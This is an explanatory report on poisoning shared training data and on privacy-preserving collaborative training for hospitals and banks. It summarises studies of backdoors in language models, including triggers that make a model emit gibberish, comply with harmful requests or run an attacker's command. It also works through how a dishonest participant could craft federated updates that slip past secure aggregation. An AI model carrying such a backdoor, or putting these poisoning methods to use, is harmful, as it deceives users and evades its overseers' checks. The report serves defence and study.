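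One likely reason is that the exams cover all of medicine. Suppose 30 of the 6,500 questions concern vaccines, and the poison turns ten right answers into wrong ones. The overall score falls by 0.15 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs.

The format of the questions probably matters too. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly just by rating the right option above the others, and still write something dangerous when a patient asks an open question. One of the five benchmarks, PubMedQA, supplies the abstract that contains the answer, so it tests reading more than medical knowledge.

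Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that asking a model directly about the vulnerable facts can also mislead. They trained eight models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and compared them with models trained on true versions of the same statements. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But when a simple program had to pick the capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers as clues, it picked the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the truthfully trained ones.

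The opposite error, in which a model passes a direct test of a fact but still acts on the false version, is more worrying for a hospital. At a lower dose, one poisoned model still preferred the true capital for some countries when tested directly, yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 card choices that moved from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way only about three times. A hospital should therefore test a model on the task it will perform, such as drafting advice to a patient, as well as on the facts behind it.

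### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since the benchmarks failed, Alber and colleagues built a filter to check what a model writes. It relies on a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". They started with a graph of facts that software had extracted from PubMed, and cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 of these triplets.

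GPT-4 first turns a passage into triplets. A second, much smaller model looks for the closest concepts and relationships in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting triplet, the filter treats the statement as potentially harmful. The software also looks for negations and reverses the verdict when it finds one. Otherwise, the filter would reject the true statement that aspirin does not treat a haemorrhagic stroke, because the graph has no triplet for aspirin treating one.

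The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement also gives its overall accuracy as 78.1%. Together, these three figures imply that about 71 of every 100 test passages were harmful. The filter caught roughly 66 of those, but it also flagged about 16 of the 29 harmless passages, which is more than half.

In ordinary use, far fewer passages would be harmful. If 7 in 100 were harmful and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would catch about six of them and wrongly flag more than 50 harmless ones, so doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

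The filter also depends on what is in its graph. A correct claim about a new treatment will look false until somebody adds it to the graph, and an outdated claim from an old paper may look true. The researchers tried a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health in place of this graph, but it had so few useful relationships that it could not connect appendicitis with appendectomy.

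The tested version of the filter sent each passage to GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so a hospital would have to replace GPT-4 before using the filter on confidential text. NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, nevertheless describes the method as easy to deploy on consumer hardware. The filter only screens the model's answers and does not change the poisoned model.

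### 250 documents at every size

Alber and colleagues extrapolated from their result to Meta's Llama 2, a much larger model trained on two trillion tokens. Because its corpus was 20 times larger than the one in their experiment, they estimated that an attack would take 20 times as many articles, or 40,000. This estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the percentage of the training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned articles.

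*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for backdoors. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

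The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

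Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not change what the model learns about the trigger.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and it held in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switched language when given the trigger more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers also fine-tuned one of Meta's models to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones.

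Ordinary testing is even less likely to reveal a backdoor than a false belief, because the test questions don't contain the trigger. One of the language-switching models scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Testing the five hospitals' lung model on scans without the trigger mark in the corner would also show nothing wrong.

### Other behaviours may cost more

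*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI threats, states as a general finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. This claim is broader than the experiments support. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, because the output only has to stop making sense. To recommend the wrong drug to one kind of patient, a model has to identify when the case applies and still write convincingly. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

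The researchers also did not show that their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers weakened it considerably. That second result slightly overstates how easily a defender could weaken a backdoor, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. Hospitals that suspected a backdoor would usually not know what it did.

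Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, even after extensive clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, their largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the command for 92.7% of test requests with one kind of trigger, but only 10.5% with another. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if even one attempt was unsafe.

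They then tested that second trigger with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and the backdoor worked slightly less often in a run with 20 times as much poison. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred documents would not reliably plant this behaviour. Scores on ordinary benchmarks again did not reveal the backdoor.

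False beliefs may follow a different rule from backdoors, because a false claim about vaccines has to compete with all the true text about vaccines in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of different sizes to favour one company over a competitor, keeping the poison at a fixed percentage of the text. The largest models were therefore trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet the effect before fine-tuning was roughly the same. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the effect should have grown, unless the smaller models had already absorbed as much bias as they could. It remains unclear whether 2,000 false vaccine articles would be enough for Llama 2 or the attacker would need the full 40,000.

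The experiments also gave conflicting results on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one ten times its size kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor became more effective as models grew. The two groups planted very different behaviours, and both used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither result is a safe basis for predictions about the leading models.

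### What a percentage cap would let through

An organiser worried about poisoning might limit each contributor to, say, 1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares that amount with the size of each corpus and the number of tokens a 1% cap would allow.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | What a 1% cap allows, as a multiple of those documents |
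|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual text) | 6 billion | 0.007% | 143 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 286 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 952 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 3,333 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 6,190 |

A 1% cap on each contributor's share of the corpus protects less as the project grows, because 1% of a larger corpus is more text while the attacker still needs only 250 documents. To keep those documents out of the largest corpus, the organiser would have to set the cap below 0.00016%, and would then need more than 600,000 contributors to fill the corpus. Five hospitals could not use even a 1% cap, because at least one of them has to supply 20% or more.

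A very small contributor could supply enough poisoned documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or perhaps 1,250 words, about the length of a detailed discharge summary. A ward that discharges ten patients a day would write 250 summaries in less than a month. To hide the false summaries among genuine ones at a rate of one in a hundred, an attacker would need 25,000 summaries. Many hospitals have that many, and all 25,000 would make up only 0.016% of the largest corpus.

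Hospitals are more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one, and fine-tuning can be poisoned with even fewer examples. Suppose each of the five hospitals supplies 20,000 examples. If 90 poisoned examples are enough, as they were for the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the dishonest hospital has to falsify fewer than one in 200 of its own.

Caps would help somewhat more against behaviours that need a lot of poisoned data. A cap of 0.05% would have halved the dose that Hu and colleagues used, but it would require at least 2,000 contributors. An organiser could instead limit the number of documents from each contributor. However, a limit low enough to rule out 250 poisoned documents would prevent honest hospitals from contributing much that is useful, and an attacker could get around it by joining under several names.

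Percentage caps stop one large hospital from dominating the model, which might otherwise work poorly for other hospitals' patients, but they offer almost no protection against a backdoor. Limiting how far any one record can change the model, as differential privacy does, would make more sense, although 250 records together can still change it much more than one can.

### False web pages and false patient records

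Most of this evidence concerns text from the open web, where an attacker can be anonymous and needs no one's permission but has little control over what gets into a corpus. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text on other people's web pages, then applied the filters developers use to remove bad data. They estimated that 0.13% of planted texts would end up in the training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which the researchers consider feasible with automated tools.

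Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish of the kind Souly's group used but left about two thirds of the false claims, so plausible falsehoods are harder to remove than gibberish. Some medical misinformation also enters training data without an attacker. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined how the contents of open training corpora lead models to repeat unsupported medical claims, and called for better filtering.

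A hospital that contributes private records is in a much stronger position to poison the model than an outsider who puts false documents online. The project's organisers want the hospital's data, so it does not have to get past a web crawler. The hospital probably also knows the format of the training examples and can choose the labels. The other hospitals cannot inspect what it sends because the records are confidential. In federated learning, it could also tamper with its model updates. Its main disadvantage is that the other hospitals know who it is.

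Private records are also harder to check against outside knowledge. A knowledge graph may help detect an article that recommends the wrong treatment for a stroke, but it cannot help detect a record of a stroke the patient never had, or a record of a healthy lung when the radiologist saw a tumour. A skilled attacker could write records that are individually plausible and mislead the model only in combination.

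There is less evidence on poisoned clinical data than on poisoned web text. The most relevant study is probably *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), in *Nature Communications*. The researchers fine-tuned medical language models on poisoned examples and tested them with real patient data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The attack changed the models' answers and made their weights larger overall. The larger weights might help defenders detect the attack, at least until attackers learn to avoid the change. An earlier study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, examined the same danger in breast cancer care.

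These studies make it credible that a hospital could poison a shared clinical model. But the attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers could choose the poison and control the training. The studies do not show how many false records one hospital would need when several honest ones contribute to the same model, or how often such poisoning happens in practice. The count of 250 comes from experiments with random text in general-purpose models, so it is not a reliable threshold for patient records or chest scans.

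For medical images, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two existing ways to find poisoned training data. Both examine how the model represents each image internally, and look for images that stand out from others with the same label. The paper also cites November 2025 guidance from a coalition of more than 400 American healthcare organisations, which names model poisoning as a threat that needs dedicated defences. Hospitals that are not allowed to see each other's scans would need attested software to run a detector like this for them inside a TEE.

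## Thirteen banks train a fraud model without pooling their records

Banks that want a joint fraud detector face much the same problem as the five hospitals. Criminals move money through several banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. But no bank may simply hand its customers' transactions to the others. Swift, the bank-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, has tried federated learning as a solution.

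Swift (2025) ran its trial with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, and announced the results in September. The participants trained a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In a separate experiment, the participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. Both experiments used "privacy-enhancing technologies", a loose term for methods of computing on data while limiting who can see it. Swift had earlier assembled a pilot group of ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank and HSBC, to try both approaches.

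Because the transactions were artificial, the trial did not put customers' data at risk or catch any real fraud. Swift planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions, but it does not appear to have announced the start of that phase by early December 2026. The closest thing to an update is FinTech Global's interview with Ittai Dayan, *Inside Rhino’s push to make privacy-preserving AML collaboration work*. Dayan runs Rhino, which Google Cloud named as supplier of the training platform. In the interview, Dayan describes a proof of concept with Swift and several banks as under way, but does not say whether the data are real.

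### What "twice as effective" leaves out

Swift's announcements don't give the detection rates behind the doubling, which could be a rise from 10% of frauds to 20%, or from 40% to 80%. They also don't give the number of false alarms, which matters more because any detector finds more frauds if it flags more payments. Suppose a million payments include 100 frauds. One bank's model flags 3,000 payments and catches 30 of the frauds, while a shared model catches 60. If the shared model also flags 3,000 payments, investigators catch twice as many frauds for the same work, but if it flags 12,000, they do four times the work and about four times as many honest customers have a payment held up.

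The comparison also doesn't show why the shared model did better. Ten million transactions average about 770,000 per institution, so the shared model probably had around 13 times as much data as the model it beat. Some of the gain may come from having more data. A third model, trained on all ten million transactions in one place, would have shown how much accuracy the banks lose by keeping their records apart, but Swift's announcements don't mention one.

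Artificial data add another difficulty, because whoever designs the frauds also decides how much the banks can learn from each other. In *Project AIKYA*, Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues describe a smaller experiment by J.P. Morgan and BNY that shows this. They trained one bank's model on payments made far from where the customer should have been, and the other's on large payments from very new accounts. Neither bank's training data contained the other's type of fraud, so a successful shared model was almost bound to cover more types of fraud than either model alone.

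Between 25% and 35% of the transactions in that experiment were anomalous, which makes false alarms look unimportant. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest payments would raise 70 false alarms if 3,000 of 10,000 payments were fraudulent, but about 100 for a single fraud if only one in 10,000 were. Swift's transactions may have been more realistic, but only a test on real payments would show how the shared model performs.

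This kind of training also can't connect records held by different banks. If stolen money passes from bank A to bank B to bank C, each bank still trains only on its own records. The shared model can learn that accounts used for laundering often forward money within an hour of receiving it, but it can't follow a particular sum. To do that, banks need to query each other directly, as in Swift's other experiment, or pool their data. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling theirs so that AI can spot scam patterns that a single bank could miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). The country's central bank is due to launch a study for a shared detection system in 2027.

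### One round of training

Banks can combine their models in the same way as the five hospitals, by a weighted average. J.P. Morgan and BNY also used this method, called federated averaging. In each round, every bank trains on transactions it has already labelled as fraudulent or honest, usually going through them several times, and returns its new weights with the number of transactions it used.

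For three banks, the average is

w_new = (n_A/n) × w_A + (n_B/n) × w_B + (n_C/n) × w_C

where n_A/n is bank A's share of all the transactions and w_A is the weight it returns. Take a single weight that controls how suspicious the model finds a payment to a country the customer has never paid before. It starts the round at 0.40.

| Bank | Transactions | Share of total | Weight returned | Change from 0.40 | Share × change |
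|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

The last column adds up to +0.07, so the new weight is 0.47. Averaging the returned weights directly gives the same answer. The server repeats this for every weight in the model.

One round of averaging is rarely enough. In the J.P. Morgan and BNY experiment, the first round made both banks' models worse, even at finding frauds they could find before, because averaging disturbed what each model had learned without adding enough from the other. The banks then retrained on their own data between rounds, and by the fourth round the shared model detected both types of fraud at both banks. Upadhyay and colleagues warn that the number of rounds needed varies a lot with the data and the model, and theirs was a tiny network with two hidden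 layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

Averaging also only makes sense if a weight means the same thing at every bank. Models usually receive a payment's size relative to what is normal, and a payment of 10,000 euros may be routine at one bank but extraordinary at another. The two banks set their scales using small extra datasets that contained both types of fraud, which is easy when the data are artificial. Real banks would have to reveal something about their customers' payments to agree on a common scale, and the researchers call agreeing on one securely an open problem.

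### Where Google Cloud placed the protection

*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024), published before the trial, contains the most detailed public plan for Swift's system. It describes a design for 12 institutions. Swift would supply a model it had already trained and manage the central server. The server would run in a TEE so that neither Swift's administrators nor the cloud provider could access the banks' updates while it combined them. The banks would also use *secure aggregation*, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates but no single bank's update.

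Dave and Santhanagopalan's account is imprecise in places. They write that the server would learn the banks' historic fraud labels but not which bank they came from. A server that adds up weights receives no labels, although it may be possible to infer some from the weights. They also promise that each bank's transactions would stay encrypted even during computation. This would need a TEE at each bank, because training on an ordinary machine requires decrypted data, but they place one only at the server.

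Swift reports that the participants combined federated learning with privacy-enhancing technologies, but does not say whether these included TEEs or secure aggregation. Dayan told FinTech Global that Rhino uses TEEs and secure multi-party computation when it combines updates, but was describing the company's general practice, not this trial. Because the transactions were artificial, the banks could have done without TEEs and secure aggregation, as J.P. Morgan and BNY did. The 2024 design is therefore evidence only of what the partners intended to build.

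### Reading records from updates

Protecting the server matters because updates can reveal the records behind them. For example, a very simple fraud model multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability of fraud, p. Let x be the payment's features, and let y be 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment. With the usual measure of error, the gradient is (p − y) × x for the weights and p − y for the bias. Anyone who has both can divide the first by the second to recover the payment's features.

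Suppose a bank trains on one fraudulent payment of 9,400 euros, made from a 12-day-old account 310 kilometres from the customer's home. The model gives it a 30% chance of fraud, so p − y is −0.7. The bank sends gradients of −6,580, −8.4 and −217 for the three weights and −0.7 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers 9,400, 12 and 310. The negative bias gradient also shows that the bank labelled the payment as fraud, because p − y is negative only when y is 1.

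Banks train on many payments before they send anything, which mixes the records together. J.P. Morgan and BNY used batches of 32 and found that five passes over the data worked best. Mixing makes exact recovery much harder but does not rule it out. In the first layer of a neural network, each neuron has its own weights and bias, so if a neuron of any common type responded to only one record in a batch, the same division recovers that record. A dishonest server can pick starting weights that make this happen more often. For the five hospitals, the features of a chest scan are its pixels, so anyone who recovers the features can see the scan.

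Upadhyay and colleagues note that research has shown ways to extract information about training data both before and after the server combines the updates. Dayan claims that a gradient is so abstracted that nobody can reconstruct the underlying case from it, which is wrong as a general statement about gradients. Rhino's own practice suggests as much, since the company adds TEEs, cryptography and noise.

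Information can leak after that point because every participant receives the combined model. With only two participants, each can work out the other's model from the average. If two banks with equal datasets get back an average weight of 0.45 and one sent 0.50, it knows that the other sent 0.40. J.P. Morgan and BNY could each have done this in their experiment. With 13 banks, a bank acting alone learns only the sum of the other twelve banks' contributions, but twelve banks that share their contributions with each other can work out the thirteenth's.

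The finished model also allows *membership inference*, an attack that establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so an attacker who already has someone's record can run it through the model and check how confident the prediction is. For a bank, this might reveal that a customer was in a set of confirmed fraud cases. It could be worse for a hospital, because if a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

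Differential privacy is the main defence that covers the finished model as well as the updates. It caps what an attacker can learn about any one record, by any method. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that it was. That is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. But the cap applies to one record, and a bank customer may have hundreds of transactions. The banks would need to set the limit per customer, which takes more noise.

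### False labels and crafted updates

Because each bank keeps its own records, it has full control over the data it trains on. An employee or intruder working with fraudsters is probably a greater threat than a dishonest bank. That person could relabel payments to the fraudsters' accounts as legitimate. The server would combine the bank's update with the others and send the resulting model to all thirteen banks, so every bank could miss fraud involving those accounts.

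Random labelling mistakes do less harm than deliberate attacks. In the J.P. Morgan and BNY experiment, the researchers deliberately labelled 10% of the anomalous payments as normal, and the shared model still learned to find both types of anomaly. But an attacker would choose false labels that all push the model towards the same error, like the few hundred poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

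An attacker who controls the bank's software can invent an update without using false labels. Suppose bank C wants the weight in the earlier example to end up at −1.00, so that the model treats payments to new countries as a sign of honesty. Banks A and B contribute 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.43. Bank C has a share of 0.2, so it needs to return −7.15, since 0.43 + 0.2 × (−7.15) = −1.00. A smaller bank would need a more extreme number, but plain federated averaging would not stop it from sending one.

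Bank C can also lie about how many transactions it has. If it reports 720,000 instead of 20,000, its share rises from 20% to 90%, and it can then steer the model with weights that look ordinary. The server doesn't receive the transactions, so it has to accept the reported number unless the banks agree on fixed shares in advance.

### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

An honest server could easily notice a weight of −7.15 next to 0.50 and 0.60, but secure aggregation hides the individual weights from it. In a common form of the protocol, each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One bank adds the mask to what it sends and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds everything up.

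Suppose A and B agree on 3.10, A and C on −1.70, and B and C on 0.90. In each pair, the bank that comes first alphabetically adds the number, and the other subtracts it.

| Bank | True contribution | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | +3.10 − 1.70 | 1.45 |
| B | +0.06 | −3.10 + 0.90 | −2.14 |
| C | −0.04 | +1.70 − 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sum | +0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

The server gets the correct total but learns nothing about bank A from 1.45. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that every masked value is equally likely. They must also handle a bank losing its connection partway through, because its masks would otherwise stay in the sum. Typically the other banks hold pieces of that bank's secret and can combine them to rebuild it.

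When bank C sends its crafted update, its contribution before masking is 0.2 × (−7.55) = −1.51, and the server receives −0.71 after masking. That looks no more suspicious than the −2.14 from bank B, which is honest. The server may notice that the weight has dropped from 0.40 to −1.00 and reject the round, but it cannot tell which bank was responsible. Bank C could then spoil every later round, or use smaller steps that nobody notices.

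A bank can partly address this problem by attaching a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. If no bank may change this weight by more than 0.25 in a round, bank C can shift the result by at most 0.05. Shifts of that size may still add up to enough to corrupt the model over many rounds, and the limit does not stop a normal-sized update trained on false labels. More thorough checks compare the updates with each other, so a person or program must be able to read them.

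Rhino's coordinator cannot attribute an update to any institution, which Dayan presents as an advantage. This helps confidentiality. But if a participant poisoned the model, the banks would have no way to find out which one, so a contract that forbids poisoning would be hard to enforce.

### Median and trimmed mean

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot move far. The simplest choice is the median. For the three banks, the server sorts 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 and takes the middle value, 0.50. If bank C sends −7.15 instead of 0.20, the median is still 0.50, whereas the weighted average would fall from 0.47 to −1.00.

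A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With three banks, dropping one value at each end leaves only the median. With 13 banks, the server could drop two at each end and average the remaining nine. This protects against two dishonest banks. The median protects against up to six, but uses less of the honest banks' information. In their simple forms, both methods ignore how much data each bank has, so banks have no reason to lie about size, but a small regional bank has as much influence as a very large one.

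The median has a drawback: it treats bank C the same whether the bank is honest or not. Bank C may serve many migrant workers who send money to relatives in several countries. Payments to new countries would then usually be harmless, and 0.20 would be the right weight for its customers, but the server would still end up at 0.50.

Robust aggregation can therefore remove the knowledge that banks join a project to obtain. Suppose a third bank joined the J.P. Morgan and BNY experiment, with the same kind of fraud as the first. The two banks that have never seen fraud from new accounts might return weights of 0.02 and 0.05 for account age, while the bank that has seen it returns 0.90. An equal average gives 0.32, which later rounds can build on, but the median gives 0.05, and the shared model hardly learns about this fraud. A neural network spreads such knowledge over many weights, so the median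 would remove it less cleanly, but the problem is the same. The five hospitals would also face it if only one of them treated a rare cancer.

Robust aggregation defends well against crude sabotage, but less well against a patient attacker who stays within the range of values that honest banks send. If honest banks return anything from 0.30 to 0.60 for a weight, a dishonest one can send 0.31 without standing out. The effect on one weight is slight, but a model may have millions of them, and the attacker can choose the most useful direction for each. The attacker has more room to do this when the honest banks' values vary more.

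### Inspecting updates inside a TEE

With a TEE, the server can check individual updates without showing them to the people who run it. In the design that Guo and colleagues call confidential federated learning, only attested code can read the updates. The banks first agree on that code, including the checks it will make. When the server starts, the program inside the TEE creates a fresh key, obtains an attestation report containing that key, and puts the report into the certificate it presents to each bank. A bank that accepts the report then has an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. It sends its update through that connection, so the operator sees only encrypted traffic.

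Inside the TEE, the program can read −7.15, connect it with bank C and leave it out. It can also calculate a median or trimmed mean, neither of which is possible on masked values without much heavier cryptography. It could also test each update on a small set of confirmed frauds supplied by several banks. If the model finds 80 of 100 test frauds without bank C's update and only 55 with it, that is a better reason to reject the update than its unusual appearance. An honest bank with unusual customers would be more likely to pass this test than a comparison with other banks, provided the test set includes frauds like its own. The test would still miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the test set.

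The banks have to decide what may leave the TEE. The new model has to leave, but a detailed explanation of why the program rejected bank C could reveal something about bank C's customers. If the program reports only the rejection, bank C may be unable to contest it, because nobody is allowed to look at the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to send bank C the full explanation and tell the other banks only that a rejection took place.

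Guo and colleagues ran both the server and the participants in confidential virtual machines and measured a 5% loss of training speed, including the time spent checking that the data had not changed. The result is encouraging, but they call it initial, and it comes from simple training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

Combining a TEE with secure aggregation gives the updates two layers of protection. *SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a cryptographic protocol to add up the updates outside the TEE. Only the sum enters the TEE, which processes it in readable form. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals. The design also addresses a weakness of secure aggregation on its own, which reveals the exact sum to the server and to any participants working with it. The TEE does not have to communicate with each participant or store a key for each,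 and the paper reports that the method adds about 1% to the work of ordinary federated learning.

But because the TEE receives only the sum, it cannot calculate a median or single out bank C. The Google Cloud design would have the same limitation if the banks masked their updates before sending them to the TEE, as a secure aggregation protocol normally requires. Reducing the TEE's workload is valuable when a project has many participants. Thirteen banks would put little load on a server, so they would gain less from the reduction and lose more by giving up the checks.

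The choice depends on which failure the banks fear more. If an attacker breaks into a TEE that holds individual updates, they can read each bank's update and try to reconstruct records from it. If the TEE holds only sums, the attacker learns much less, but a poisoned update gets through even when the TEE works as intended. Fraudsters have an obvious motive to corrupt a fraud model, so checking individual updates seems worth the added exposure, especially if each bank also adds noise to its update before sending it.

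Even these checks examine only what a bank sends. An employee could mark a few hundred fraudulent payments as legitimate and then run the agreed training program. The resulting update would be of normal size, and the test set might not include the frauds it teaches the model to ignore. A TEE at the bank would not help, because attestation cannot reveal false labels.

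## Citadel++: training on pooled data inside trusted execution environments

In federated learning, each contributor controls the program that trains on its data. In Citadel++, contributors instead upload encrypted records to a rented cloud, where trusted execution environments (TEEs) decrypt them and train the model. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, HKUST in Hong Kong and KAUST in Saudi Arabia built the system. They published *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* in December 2024 and revised it in April 2025.

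A contributor to Citadel++ controls only its data, not the program that computes the updates, so it cannot return a weight of −7.15 as the dishonest bank could. The model owner's code and weights also stay secret, even from the hospitals. In the system's predecessor, *Citadel* (2021), contributors had to be able to inspect the code that handled their data. Dropping that requirement makes the system more attractive to companies but much harder to secure, and most of its mechanisms exist to address that difficulty.

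### One hospital's scans, from upload to model

Suppose one of the five hospitals contributes its 10,000 scans. It encrypts them with a key it chooses and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, which Citadel++ treats as untrusted. The software company encrypts and uploads its starting model and its training code. The training code consists of *data handling code*, which computes gradients from the scans, and *model updating code*, which combines the gradients and changes the weights.

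The hospital entrusts its key to Citadel++'s key distribution service, a program of about 1,000 lines that runs in its own TEE. Before sending the key, the hospital requests an attestation report and checks that the service is running the published source code. It then sends the key with the terms it has agreed to for the training session, such as which code may use the scans and under what privacy settings.

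A management service then starts the session by launching one data handling component for each hospital, one model updating component, and an admin component to coordinate them. Each component runs in its own confidential virtual machine, so no single machine holds all five datasets in readable form, even though they are all in one cloud.

The hospital's component downloads the encrypted scans and requests the key. The key service releases it only after checking that the component is running the right software in a genuine TEE and has the session terms the hospital agreed to. The management service doesn't have to be trustworthy, because if it had substituted weaker privacy settings, the terms would not match and the scans would stay encrypted. After releasing the key, the key service deletes its copy, so the company cannot run a second session on the same scans without going back to the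 hospital.

The outside attestation service that verifies the hardware's reports is a weak point in this procedure, because Citadel++ allows either the chip maker or the cloud provider to run it. A hospital that distrusts the cloud provider should insist on the chip maker's service.

In every training iteration, each hospital's component loads the current model and a batch of scans, computes the gradients, adds a random mask from the admin component, and sends the encrypted result to the model updating component. That component adds up the results from all five hospitals and produces the next model. Training stops when the model is accurate enough, after the agreed number of iterations, or when the admin component detects that the session has used up its privacy budget, the total ε that the hospitals agreed to.

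Only the finished model leaves, and it goes to the company. If the hospitals want to use it, they need a contract that allows it, because the design treats the weights as the company's secret.

### Noise between the scans and the company

Citadel++ adds three mechanisms to the older Citadel. One is a *privacy barrier*, which keeps the company from reconstructing scans from the gradients or the finished model. The barrier builds on DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard way to train a model with differential privacy.

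DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step in two ways. It first *clips* each record's gradient g, which means shrinking it if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each weight's total. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ × C, where σ sets the strength of the protection. Clipping prevents any one patient from changing the total by more than a known amount, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

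Take a model with two weights, a limit of C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (3.0, 4.0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (2.7, 5.2) | | (0.3, 2.0) |

Without clipping, the second patient would dominate the sum. If the random noise is 0.4 for one weight and −0.7 for the other, the program gets (0.7, 1.3) and divides by three to get an average gradient of about (0.23, 0.43). The noise badly distorts this average because there are only three patients. With 3,000 patients, the program would divide noise of the same size by 3,000, so it would distort the average much less.

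In ordinary DP-SGD, whoever adds this noise sees the exact gradients. In Citadel++ the admin component generates the noise inside a TEE and hides it in the masks. The masks in secure aggregation cancel out exactly, but these add up to the noise. Here is one weight, with three hospitals for brevity:

| Hospital | Clipped gradients | Mask | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 4.10 | 4.40 |
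| B | 0.50 | −6.25 | −5.75 |
| C | −0.20 | 2.22 | 2.02 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

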